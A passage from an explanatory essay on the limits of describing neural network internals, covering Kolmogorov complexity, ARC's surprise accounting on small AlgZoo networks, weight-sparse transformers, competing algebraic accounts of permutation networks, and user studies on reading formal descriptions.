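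The argument works for functions as well as strings. If Shen's estimate is right, nobody can prove from the standard axioms that a given language model needs a complete description longer than 100,000 bits (about 14,000 characters, or five pages), even if its weights take up billions of bits. Nor could anyone prove that a particular answer needs the 1,000,000 bits in the example for Suzuki and Wang's inequality.

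Proving that a shorter description exists is much easier than proving that none does, since it only requires producing one and showing that it is correct. A computer can search for one by running every shorter program for longer and longer. The search will eventually find the shortest description, but some programs run forever, so there is no general way to know when it has. If a researcher says that a feature has no shorter description, an auditor should normally take this to mean that nobody has found one.

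### Noughts and crosses, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording argue less formally that some networks have no short description people could use. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to condense Go into books of advice, without much success. Lillicrap and Kording argue that any small set of rules for Go leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity.

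Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that deal with the everyday world to be harder still to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a system that knows them has to store them, and people know about tens of thousands of kinds of objects. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed networks were not understandable either.

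The Kolmogorov complexity of a network is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, however long that program takes to run. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, so its weights follow from the rules of Go, the training code and a series of random numbers. If a short formula generates the random numbers and the computer always does its arithmetic in the same order, a fairly short program can reproduce the trained network exactly, though running it would take an enormous amount of computation. By this measure the network is highly compressible, but someone who read the program would not learn why the network prefers one move to another. An exact description can therefore be short and still explain almost nothing about how the network works. For a network trained on photographs or text, the same kind of description would also have to include the training data.

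Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless recommend studying how networks learn instead of what they have learned. The architecture, the learning rule and the objective fit into a few pages, and people who understand them can change them and build new systems. This is good advice for engineers, though they mainly intend it for neuroscientists, who they think should ask how the brain learns to work. It is less helpful to an auditor, because the same training procedure can produce networks that differ internally, as Yip and colleagues' modular-addition networks did. An auditor couldn't have determined from the training code which kind of network they had.

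Researchers have decoded parts of several trained networks since 2019. Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test for this work, which is that a useful description language would let people write a capable network without training it. ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number and Swaroop's cosine-wave networks for modular addition pass a small version of this test. Both tasks have very short rules, so they are closer to noughts and crosses than to Go, and these successes are consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's argument.

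The results from large language models also fit Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Researchers have labelled millions of features, but those labels describe only part of the system. Lillicrap and Kording predicted that compressed approximations of complex systems would tend to perform badly, and GPT-4 did get much worse when researchers replaced some of its activations with a reconstruction from autoencoder features. But this result shows the limits of one method of description, and a better method might lose much less performance.

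## Look for the parts that have no shorter description

When a description doesn't account for part of a network's behaviour, that part may have a short description that nobody has found, or it may have none. In a large language model, it is usually impossible to tell which. ARC's AlgZoo is a much better place to look, because its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and do tasks that can be stated in one sentence. If researchers can't describe every part of these networks, they are unlikely to manage it for a large language model.

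### Explanations as estimates

ARC's researchers define an explanation of a network as a *mechanistic estimate* of how well it performs, meaning an estimate deduced from the weights instead of inferred from sample inputs. Running a network on a thousand random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy but doesn't show why it is accurate. A crude mechanistic estimate is that a network choosing between ten positions will be right 10% of the time. An estimate that uses more of the network's structure should get closer to the true figure.

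ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a rough argument from the weights suggests an average output of 0, but someone runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 because it assumes the untested inputs are similar. A mechanistic estimate combines the hundred known outputs with the original guess of 0 for the rest, so with a million possible inputs it would rise only to 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects the weights to contain a reason, and the mechanistic estimate can't reach 1 until someone supplies that reason.

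This definition doesn't mention a human reader. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and that an algorithm would process it instead. When ARC's researchers say they fully understand a network, they mean that their estimate meets a numerical standard, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a person could follow the explanation.

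### Surprise accounting

The numerical standard is *surprise accounting*, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out with a simple formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts every check it required that could have turned out differently. A check with two equally likely results adds 1 bit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is for someone who accepts it.

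ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves, which read the same inputs and feed into one final gate. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. These explanations account for more and more of that behaviour:

| What the explanation points out | Bits to check it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
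| The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but the final explanation depends on it. Someone partway through may therefore see little sign that they are close to a good explanation.

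ARC decides whether the total surprise is low enough by comparing it with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also in bits. For example, picking networks at random until one passes a test that only 1 in 1,024 would pass takes 10 bits of optimisation. If the surprise is no greater than the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The rule is useful because nobody can generally prove that a description is the shortest possible. But the figures depend on what someone considers possible in advance, so noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit only if the alternative was an AND.

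Some explanations that are just lists also satisfy the rule. If a network has memorised a set of facts, ARC considers a lookup table good enough, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

### A network with ten weights

AlgZoo's smallest network for finding the second-largest number reads two numbers and picks the position of the smaller one. It has two neurons, whose values are s₁ and s₂. ARC built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. When a new input *x* arrives, it computes

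new s₁ = ReLU(−s₁ + s₂ + *x*)

new s₂ = ReLU(s₁ − s₂ − *x*)

After the second input, the score for the first position is s₁ − s₂ and the score for the second is s₂ − s₁. With the inputs 1 and 3, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Both neurons start at zero. The input 1 gives ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, so the state is (1, 0).
2. The input 3 gives ReLU(−1 + 0 + 3) = 2 and ReLU(1 − 0 − 3) = 0, so the state is (2, 0).
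3. The scores are 2 and −2. The network picks the first position, which is correct because 1 is smaller than 3.

Algebra shows that this always works. After a first input *a*, s₁ − s₂ equals *a* whether *a* is positive or negative. A second input *b* therefore changes the state to ReLU(*b* − *a*) and ReLU(*a* − *b*), and the scores are *b* − *a* and *a* − *b*. The hand-built network's output thus has an exact one-line description: each position's score is the other input minus its own, so the smaller input always scores higher.

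The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights have different sizes. ARC's researchers first rescaled the neurons so that the weights on the input were exactly 1 and −1, which doesn't affect the answers. They then divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the first score minus the second has the form

*q* · *b* − *p* · *a*

where *p* and *q* are positive numbers that depend on the region. In the hand-built network, *p* and *q* are always equal. In four regions of the trained network, they differ, but always in a direction that keeps the answer right. The other two regions contain the inputs where *a* and *b* are equal or nearly so, and there *p* and *q* have to match closely. They match to about 1 part in 2,048. The network is wrong only for pairs of inputs in two thin wedges beside the line *a* = *b*. For normally distributed inputs, these wedges contain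 about 1 pair in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which of *p* and *q* is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That *p* and *q* match to 1 part in 2,048 in each of two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
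| **Total** | **40** |

The calculation gives the error rate nearly exactly, so almost no surprise is left over. ARC argues that training plausibly also used about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make *p* and *q* almost equal. ARC therefore counts the network as fully understood. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how much optimisation took place. The only firm limit ARC gives is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits each.

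The count also seems to be 4 bits too high. In the four regions where *p* and *q* differ, only one neuron is on at the end, and its value is either *b* minus some multiple of *a* or the reverse. That multiple is the size of one of the weights between neurons, and it is also the ratio of *p* to *q*. The 14-bit check already shows whether each of these weights is larger than 1, and therefore whether *p* is larger than *q*. An explanation with 36 bits is enough, so even for a network with ten weights, the first full explanation wasn't the shortest.

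### Networks with 32 and 432 weights

Checking one region at a time works only in very small networks. The number of regions grows so quickly with depth that the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate of its accuracy is roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure of this than they were for the smaller one. They used what they learned to build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

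The 432-weight network, which is right 95.3% of the time, has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features instead. The five neurons it decoded keep track of the largest input so far (or zero, if that is larger), and three of them leave out one particular input:

| Neuron | Approximate value after each input |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest so far, leaving out the latest input |
| 4 | How much the latest input raised the largest so far |
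| 7 | The largest so far, minus the latest input |
| 6 | The largest so far, leaving out the second-latest input, minus the latest input |
| 1 | The largest so far, leaving out the third-latest input, minus the latest input |

Neuron 1 adds the values of neurons 2, 4 and 6, subtracts neuron 7 and the new input, and applies a ReLU. Suppose the inputs are 2, 5, 3 and 1. Just before the 1 arrives, neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 have the values 5, 0, 0 and 2, so neuron 1 becomes ReLU(5 + 0 + 0 − 2 − 1) = 2. This equals the largest input excluding the third-latest, which is 3, minus the latest input, which is 1.

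These features help explain why neuron 7 would be useful. Leaving out the largest input changes the maximum to the second-largest number, while leaving out any other input doesn't change it. A network that can leave out each input in turn can therefore work out which number is largest and how big the second-largest is. ARC's hand-built network of 22 neurons does this for all ten positions.

ARC couldn't describe most of the other eleven neurons, which are more densely connected. Readers have since made some progress in the comments on ARC's article. One found that a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far accounted for about 99% of the variation in the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, measured just before each new input is added. The weights depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. The four neurons include neuron 8, for which ARC had no formula.

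Another reader, Keane, found that the network is always right if every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that switching off almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so the undeciphered neurons matter. The network's calculation is linear once we know which neurons are on at each step, and Keane studied it with a separate table of numbers for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest inputs can occupy. This is simpler, but still far from one formula per neuron. Neither reader has produced a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says that an estimate as good as sampling would be a major breakthrough for most of its larger networks.

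### Described or only pointed at

Suppose an auditor asks what neuron 9 in this network represents, and a researcher answers, "It represents whatever neuron 9 computes." The same answer would be true of any neuron in any network, no matter what the neuron computed, so it identifies the feature without describing it.

The researcher could instead give the auditor a list of all the weights that affect neuron 9. This list is a description, because it would be false of a network with different weights, but it explains no more than the network itself does.

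Labels can have the same problem. If someone asks how a language model recognises Arabic, "it has an Arabic feature" identifies where to look but doesn't answer the question. The feature might respond to Arabic letters or to Arabic grammar, and these would need very different explanations.

Whether neuron 9 has a better description may depend on whether it is a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) consider two definitions that Olah also discusses. A feature could be any function of the input, or any property that people can interpret. Neuron 9 is a feature by the first definition, but not by the second until somebody interprets it. Elhage and colleagues mostly have in mind a third definition, that a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron.

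By this third definition, neuron 9 might be a mixture of several features that a network with sixteen neurons has too few neurons to represent separately. The features could be the ten "largest, leaving one out" values, for which ARC's hand-built network needs 22 neurons. If so, the auditor should ask for a description of the mixture, not a short description of neuron 9 alone. However, nobody has shown that training a larger network would reliably produce those values. The definition is also hard to apply because it depends on what would happen in a network that may not exist.

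Another difficulty is that some quantities are not naturally properties of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times usually keeps a counter, whose value isn't tied to anything interesting about the input or the output. Someone who collected examples on which the counter was high would probably find no pattern, but anyone who read the program would immediately understand the counter from how the program uses it. Similarly, a neuron with no short description in terms of the input may have a short one in terms of the neurons around it.

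Some researchers who work on sparse autoencoders also doubt that everything a network has learned corresponds to a feature. A chess program may choose a move because it searched hundreds of continuations and that move did best on average. The choice appears somewhere inside the program, but the reason may be spread across the whole search. The only complete description of that reason could well be the search itself, in which case there would be no missing feature to find.

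Locating a feature is still useful. An auditor who knows where neuron 9 is can record its values, switch it off and see which answers change. But the auditor should list the neuron as "not yet described" rather than count it as explained.

### None found and none exists

Failing to find a shorter description of a feature does little to prove that none exists. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into the network and left eleven neurons undeciphered, but a reader then found a good approximation for one of them. A researcher who reports that a feature has no shorter description should therefore say what kinds of description they tried and how long they looked.

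Some features may have no shorter description, and this is not always a failure of understanding. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter. By chance, the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. A good explanation would point out that the other 90 bits make no difference. After that, all anyone can do is go through the 1,024 outputs, and someone who has the full list isn't missing anything, because there is no pattern to find.

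ARC uses *sophistication* to separate structure from chance. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of a description of its structure alone, whereas its Kolmogorov complexity also includes the random details. A long series of coin tosses has very low sophistication, because "it's random" covers everything important about it. An auditor would ideally know a feature's sophistication, but this is no easier to calculate than its Kolmogorov complexity.

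Researchers can make good predictions about networks whose weights have no pattern. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies untrained networks with random weights. Its method approximates how each layer in turn changes the distribution of the inputs, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation, over a very wide range of compute budgets. In some cases it needs less than a hundredth of the computation. The random weights almost certainly can't be compressed, so some kinds of prediction don't require a short exact description.

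The method depends on the weights being random. ARC hasn't yet extended it to trained networks, where particular patterns matter much more, and its public contest to improve such estimates also uses random networks. This work therefore doesn't solve the problem of the 432-weight network.

A short description can also exist but be practically impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could learn anything from the code except what the program outputs. ARC points out that the same would apply to a network's weights. If someone scrambled a network that used a simple method, studying the finished weights wouldn't reveal that method. ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, but this wouldn't help an auditor who receives only the finished network.

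ARC's research programme depends on separating these questions. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he gives less than a 50% chance. His main evidence is that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained the surprising patterns they noticed.

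That impressive record may not carry over well to neurons. Mathematicians mostly notice patterns simple enough to state, and these may be unusually likely to have explanations that people can find. Training, by contrast, selects neurons only because they help a network do its task. ARC also acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

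### Training networks to be simpler

Developers may be able to avoid some of these problems by training networks that are easier to describe. The neurons that ARC decoded had few strong connections, so an obvious approach is to give every neuron few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

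They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining part, called a *circuit*, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One quantity in it is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first quantity to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This is a complete description of the circuit, and it is easy to follow.

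Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two square brackets at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model closes two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size.

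Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Circuits for more complicated tasks still contain neurons that do several jobs at once. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

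A small circuit can also be misleading. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and found that sparse models do usually have smaller circuits. But removing parts of a model can create a method that the whole model doesn't use. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that would do a nonsense task, following male names with "is" and female names with "when". A circuit of about 30 parts did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for choosing the right pronoun. In another test, the full model was right 81% of the time on a kind of sentence that Drori hadn't used to find the circuits, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

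Drori blames the method of removing parts, not sparse training itself. His results may also overstate the problem in OpenAI's work, because he set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Still, an auditor who receives a small, readable circuit should test whether it predicts what the full model does on new kinds of input, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists.

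Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, don't choose a task in advance. They switch off one weight at a time and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short Python test for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To pass, the test must account for most of the weight's effect on text the language model hasn't seen, and it must apply to at most half of all positions.

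By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's have such a description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no description that passes. Some may have a simple one that the tests can't express, because the tests are based on nearby words and can't easily refer to meaning or track a long passage. The descriptions that do pass are also incomplete, since they specify when a weight matters but not what it computes.

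None of this directly describes a dense model that is already in use. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction (2026)* looks for sparse, readable parts in such models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that the two models share some features, but an auditor would need to know how much of the dense model's behaviour the sparse one leaves out.

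## Find out who can follow the mathematics

The formula for neuron 7 needs only school arithmetic, and the integral for modular addition needs some calculus. The published descriptions of networks that combine permutations are harder to follow because they use algebra that most auditors have never studied. Even specialists who know this algebra have disagreed about what the networks do.

### Shuffling five cards

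A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of five cards in a row. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing one after another has the same effect as a single shuffle. The networks receive two shuffles and give a score to each of the 120 possible results. They have a single layer of ReLU neurons, usually 128 of them, and after training they get nearly all of the 14,400 pairs right.

Mathematicians call the 120 shuffles a *group* because combining any two gives a shuffle in the set, one shuffle changes nothing, and every shuffle can be undone by a shuffle in the set. The hours on a clock also form a group, so modular addition is a simpler version of the same task. The main difference is that the order of two shuffles usually matters, unlike the order of two numbers in a sum.

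### Two descriptions of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, use *representations* to describe the networks. A representation gives each member of a group a matrix (a square table of numbers), so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For a clock, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. For the shuffles, the simplest useful representation gives each shuffle a single number, 1 if the shuffle consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. Another, the "standard" representation, uses four-by-four matrices.

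According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two shuffles.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is the candidate's score.

If the candidate is right, undoing it puts every card back where it started, and the matrix for "no change" has the highest possible diagonal total.

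A candidate's score is the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. This is because the diagonal total in the standard representation is the number of cards that end up back where they started, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

The evidence looked strong. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the scores from these two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's own scores. Replacing the network's scores with the predicted ones reduced the loss by 70%. They also reported finding the matrices in the weights and their product in the neurons. When they removed the standard representation's product from the neurons, the network did worse than guessing.

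Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same way but reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Their description uses *subgroups*, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, the 24 shuffles that don't move the card in place 5 form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives the 24 shuffles that move the card from place 5 to place 1. A set made this way is called a *coset*.

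One of their examples is a neuron that adds two numbers, one for each shuffle, and applies ReLU:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first shuffle puts the card from place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Where the second shuffle gets the card for place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle puts the card in place 4, and the second moves the card in place 4 to place 1, the numbers are 2 and −2, which cancel. They cancel only when the two shuffles together move the card from place 5 to place 1, so if the neuron is on, the combined shuffle doesn't make that move. Other neurons rule out other moves. There are 25 possible moves from one place to another, including staying in place, and knowing which of them happen is enough to identify the shuffle.

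Stander and colleagues found this kind of structure in over 99% of the neurons in 228 networks, 100 of which they had trained on six cards. But they found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, apart from the single numbers 1 and −1. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. On their account, a candidate's score depends on how many cosets it shares with the right answer. In the card example, each coset contains all the shuffles that put a particular card in a particular place, so two shuffles share one coset for every card they put in the same place. The standard representation gives the same count, so nobody could have chosen between the two descriptions by looking at the network's scores.

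### What both accounts left out

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Their own description uses sets of vectors that a representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. For four cards, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron. For five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, an arrangement nobody can picture.

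This case also has a version with cards. The formula requires all 25 kinds of neuron to use the same list of five numbers, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 in the table. The neurons' combined effect on a candidate answer is then as follows:

1. Choose a card, and let *k* be the place where the first shuffle puts it.
2. Let *j* be the place where the card would have to be at that point for the candidate to be right about where it ends up.
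3. If *k* is larger than *j*, the candidate loses 2 × (*k* − *j*) points. Otherwise it loses nothing.
4. Do the same for the other four cards and add up the losses.

The right answer loses nothing, because *k* equals *j* for every card. Any wrong answer loses something, because *k* and *j* each take every value from 1 to 5 once, so if *k* is too small for one card, it must be too large for another. This also explains how the network copes with ReLU, which discards the cases where *k* is too small. Stander and colleagues had thought that extra neurons needed to make up for the lost information.

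The formula also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and at least 100 for the other.

Wu and colleagues tested their account by turning it into a compact proof of accuracy and applying it to 100 newly trained networks. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Many of these differed from the formula, for instance because their neurons didn't share one list of numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all the networks have the properties that the earlier teams had found.

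Wu and colleagues also tried to build a proof from the coset account, but it guaranteed nothing for any network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement, and their version may have made worst-case assumptions more often than necessary.

### What an auditor could have settled

An auditor who didn't know this algebra probably couldn't have settled the dispute. Knowing it wasn't enough either, since both of the original teams did. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, points out that the method based on representations is proven to give the right answers, but only experiments can show that networks use it. The teams disagreed about whether networks use it.

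An auditor could have repeated the experiments without understanding the theory. Stander and colleagues changed their networks to test predictions of their coset account. Reversing the sign of the numbers for one shuffle reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs for both did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the loss even smaller, which they say the representation account doesn't predict. These results look convincing, and they helped persuade Stander and colleagues. But Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network that the coset account cannot fit, and got qualitatively similar results. An auditor who relied on these experiments would probably have accepted an incomplete description.

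Running the proof program wouldn't have settled the dispute either, since it can't show whether the coset proof failed because of the coset account or because of how Wu and colleagues translated it.

The versions with cards would have helped more. Someone who has never heard of a coset can follow them and ask sensible questions, such as where the numbers in the table come from. But only a specialist can write these versions and check that they match the algebra. They also don't cover everything the networks learn. Some of the neurons Stander and colleagues found correspond to a subgroup of 20 shuffles whose cosets don't depend on where any single card goes, so there is no equivalent of the table above for them.

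Auditors may continue to receive both kinds of description. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops the theory of how networks learn representations. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, use cosets to explain networks that keep track of a long series of operations. They trained one network on the 12 shuffles of four cards that can be made with an even number of swaps. Late in a long series, it identified which set of four shuffles contained the result 99.96% of the time, but it identified the result itself only 25% of the time. The coset description predicts the 25%, because a network that can identify only the set has a one in four chance of picking the right shuffle.

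### Reading logical formulas

Disputes between specialists don't show how well other people read formal descriptions. Experiments on readers are better evidence, though none of them have used permutation networks.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what a system must do over time. In this notation, G[0,10](*x* < 5) means that *x* must stay below 5 from time 0 to time 10. Replacing G with F means that *x* must be below 5 at some point in that period. Researchers use such formulas to describe how robots behave, and often call the formulas interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none had tested it on anyone except the paper's own authors.

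Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, including some specialists in formal logic. The participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a set of rules for the blue team's robots. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would keep the robots safe and win the game. There were three possible answers:

- Every such plan wins.
- No plan can follow the rules.
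- Some plans follow the rules but lose.

Each person received an explanation of the notation and some practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performers could earn a bonus.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give 33%, but approving every set of rules without reading it would give about 50%, because half of the sets were good.

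Participants usually judged good rules correctly, but they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor could easily make the same mistake with a formula for a network feature, approving it after checking that it fits two or three inputs.

The way the rules were presented made no significant difference. Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Many preferred the English but did no better with it. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, although the longest had only 49 symbols.

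People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with it were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. With so few experts, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no reason to treat an expert's confidence as evidence that the expert is right.

We can't infer from the 45% figure how well professional auditors would do. They would have more time and training, and would lose more than 67 cents for a mistake, but the descriptions they read may be much harder than rules for a simple game. The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over to auditors, since Siu and colleagues found signs of it in earlier studies of readers trained in formal logic.

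### Structured descriptions of features

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from tests of descriptions of features in a language model. It introduces a small notation for the text that activates a feature. A *symbol* is an exact piece of text, a *lexeme* is any form of a word, and a *field* is anything in a category. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` means a time followed by "p.m.". Another element restricts a pattern to a context, such as politics.

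The study's 24 participants were all AI experts from the researchers' own organisation. Boggust and colleagues chose 12 features from GPT-2 that had accurate descriptions both in ordinary English and in the new notation. Each participant read three descriptions of each type and, for each description, wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers then ran the phrases through the model. A participant's score was the feature's highest value on the three matching phrases minus its value on the near miss.

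For 9 of the 12 features, average scores were at least as good with the new notation as with English descriptions. The English descriptions sometimes misled people with extra detail. One feature responds to "expected to", but its English description also mentioned anticipation of future events. One participant therefore thought that a sentence about the meaning of the phrase wouldn't activate the feature, but it did so strongly.

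English descriptions did clearly better than the notation for two features, because the notation contained too little detail. After reading `[:field days of the week:]`, many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description included specific events, which led people to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

This is the most relevant of the experiments, because it used real network features and compared people's predictions with what the model did. But it was small, with an average of only six people reading each description, and Boggust and colleagues present it mainly as a source of qualitative insight. It also left out inaccurate descriptions, so it can't show whether readers would notice one.

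More importantly, these descriptions aren't exact, and they use familiar concepts. Readers understand the category "musician" only because they already know about musicians, and it can still mislead them. One feature with that description responds to the names of famous musicians, while a reader might expect it to respond to "guitarist". The study shows that a clear structure can help people with features that have everyday names, but not that it would help with a feature that has none.

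### Knowing the formula and missing the mistake

Readers can also understand a formula well but fail to notice when it gives a bad answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, so its formula was exact and needed no advanced mathematics. Some people saw the formula and others saw only the prediction. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but both versions gave the same predictions.

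As expected, people who saw the two-part formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't make better use of its predictions than people who saw an eight-part model with its formula hidden.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms there were, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula, and therefore the $350,000, corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country, and got the same result.

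The researchers suspected that the formula was distracting people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the mistake better in the third experiment, in which everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model.

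These were members of the public, and the mistake was in the model, not in the description. An auditor can still be in the same position, because the formula for a feature may be perfectly accurate while the feature is a bad guide to what the network should do. Predicting a feature's value and noticing that the value is inappropriate are different skills, so an auditor who has shown one may not have the other.

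### Training, notation and tools

People who favour formal descriptions can reply that these readers lacked the right preparation. People have to learn to read sheet music and balance sheets, and we don't call either unreadable because beginners struggle with it. This is a fair point, and there is some evidence on how much preparation helps.

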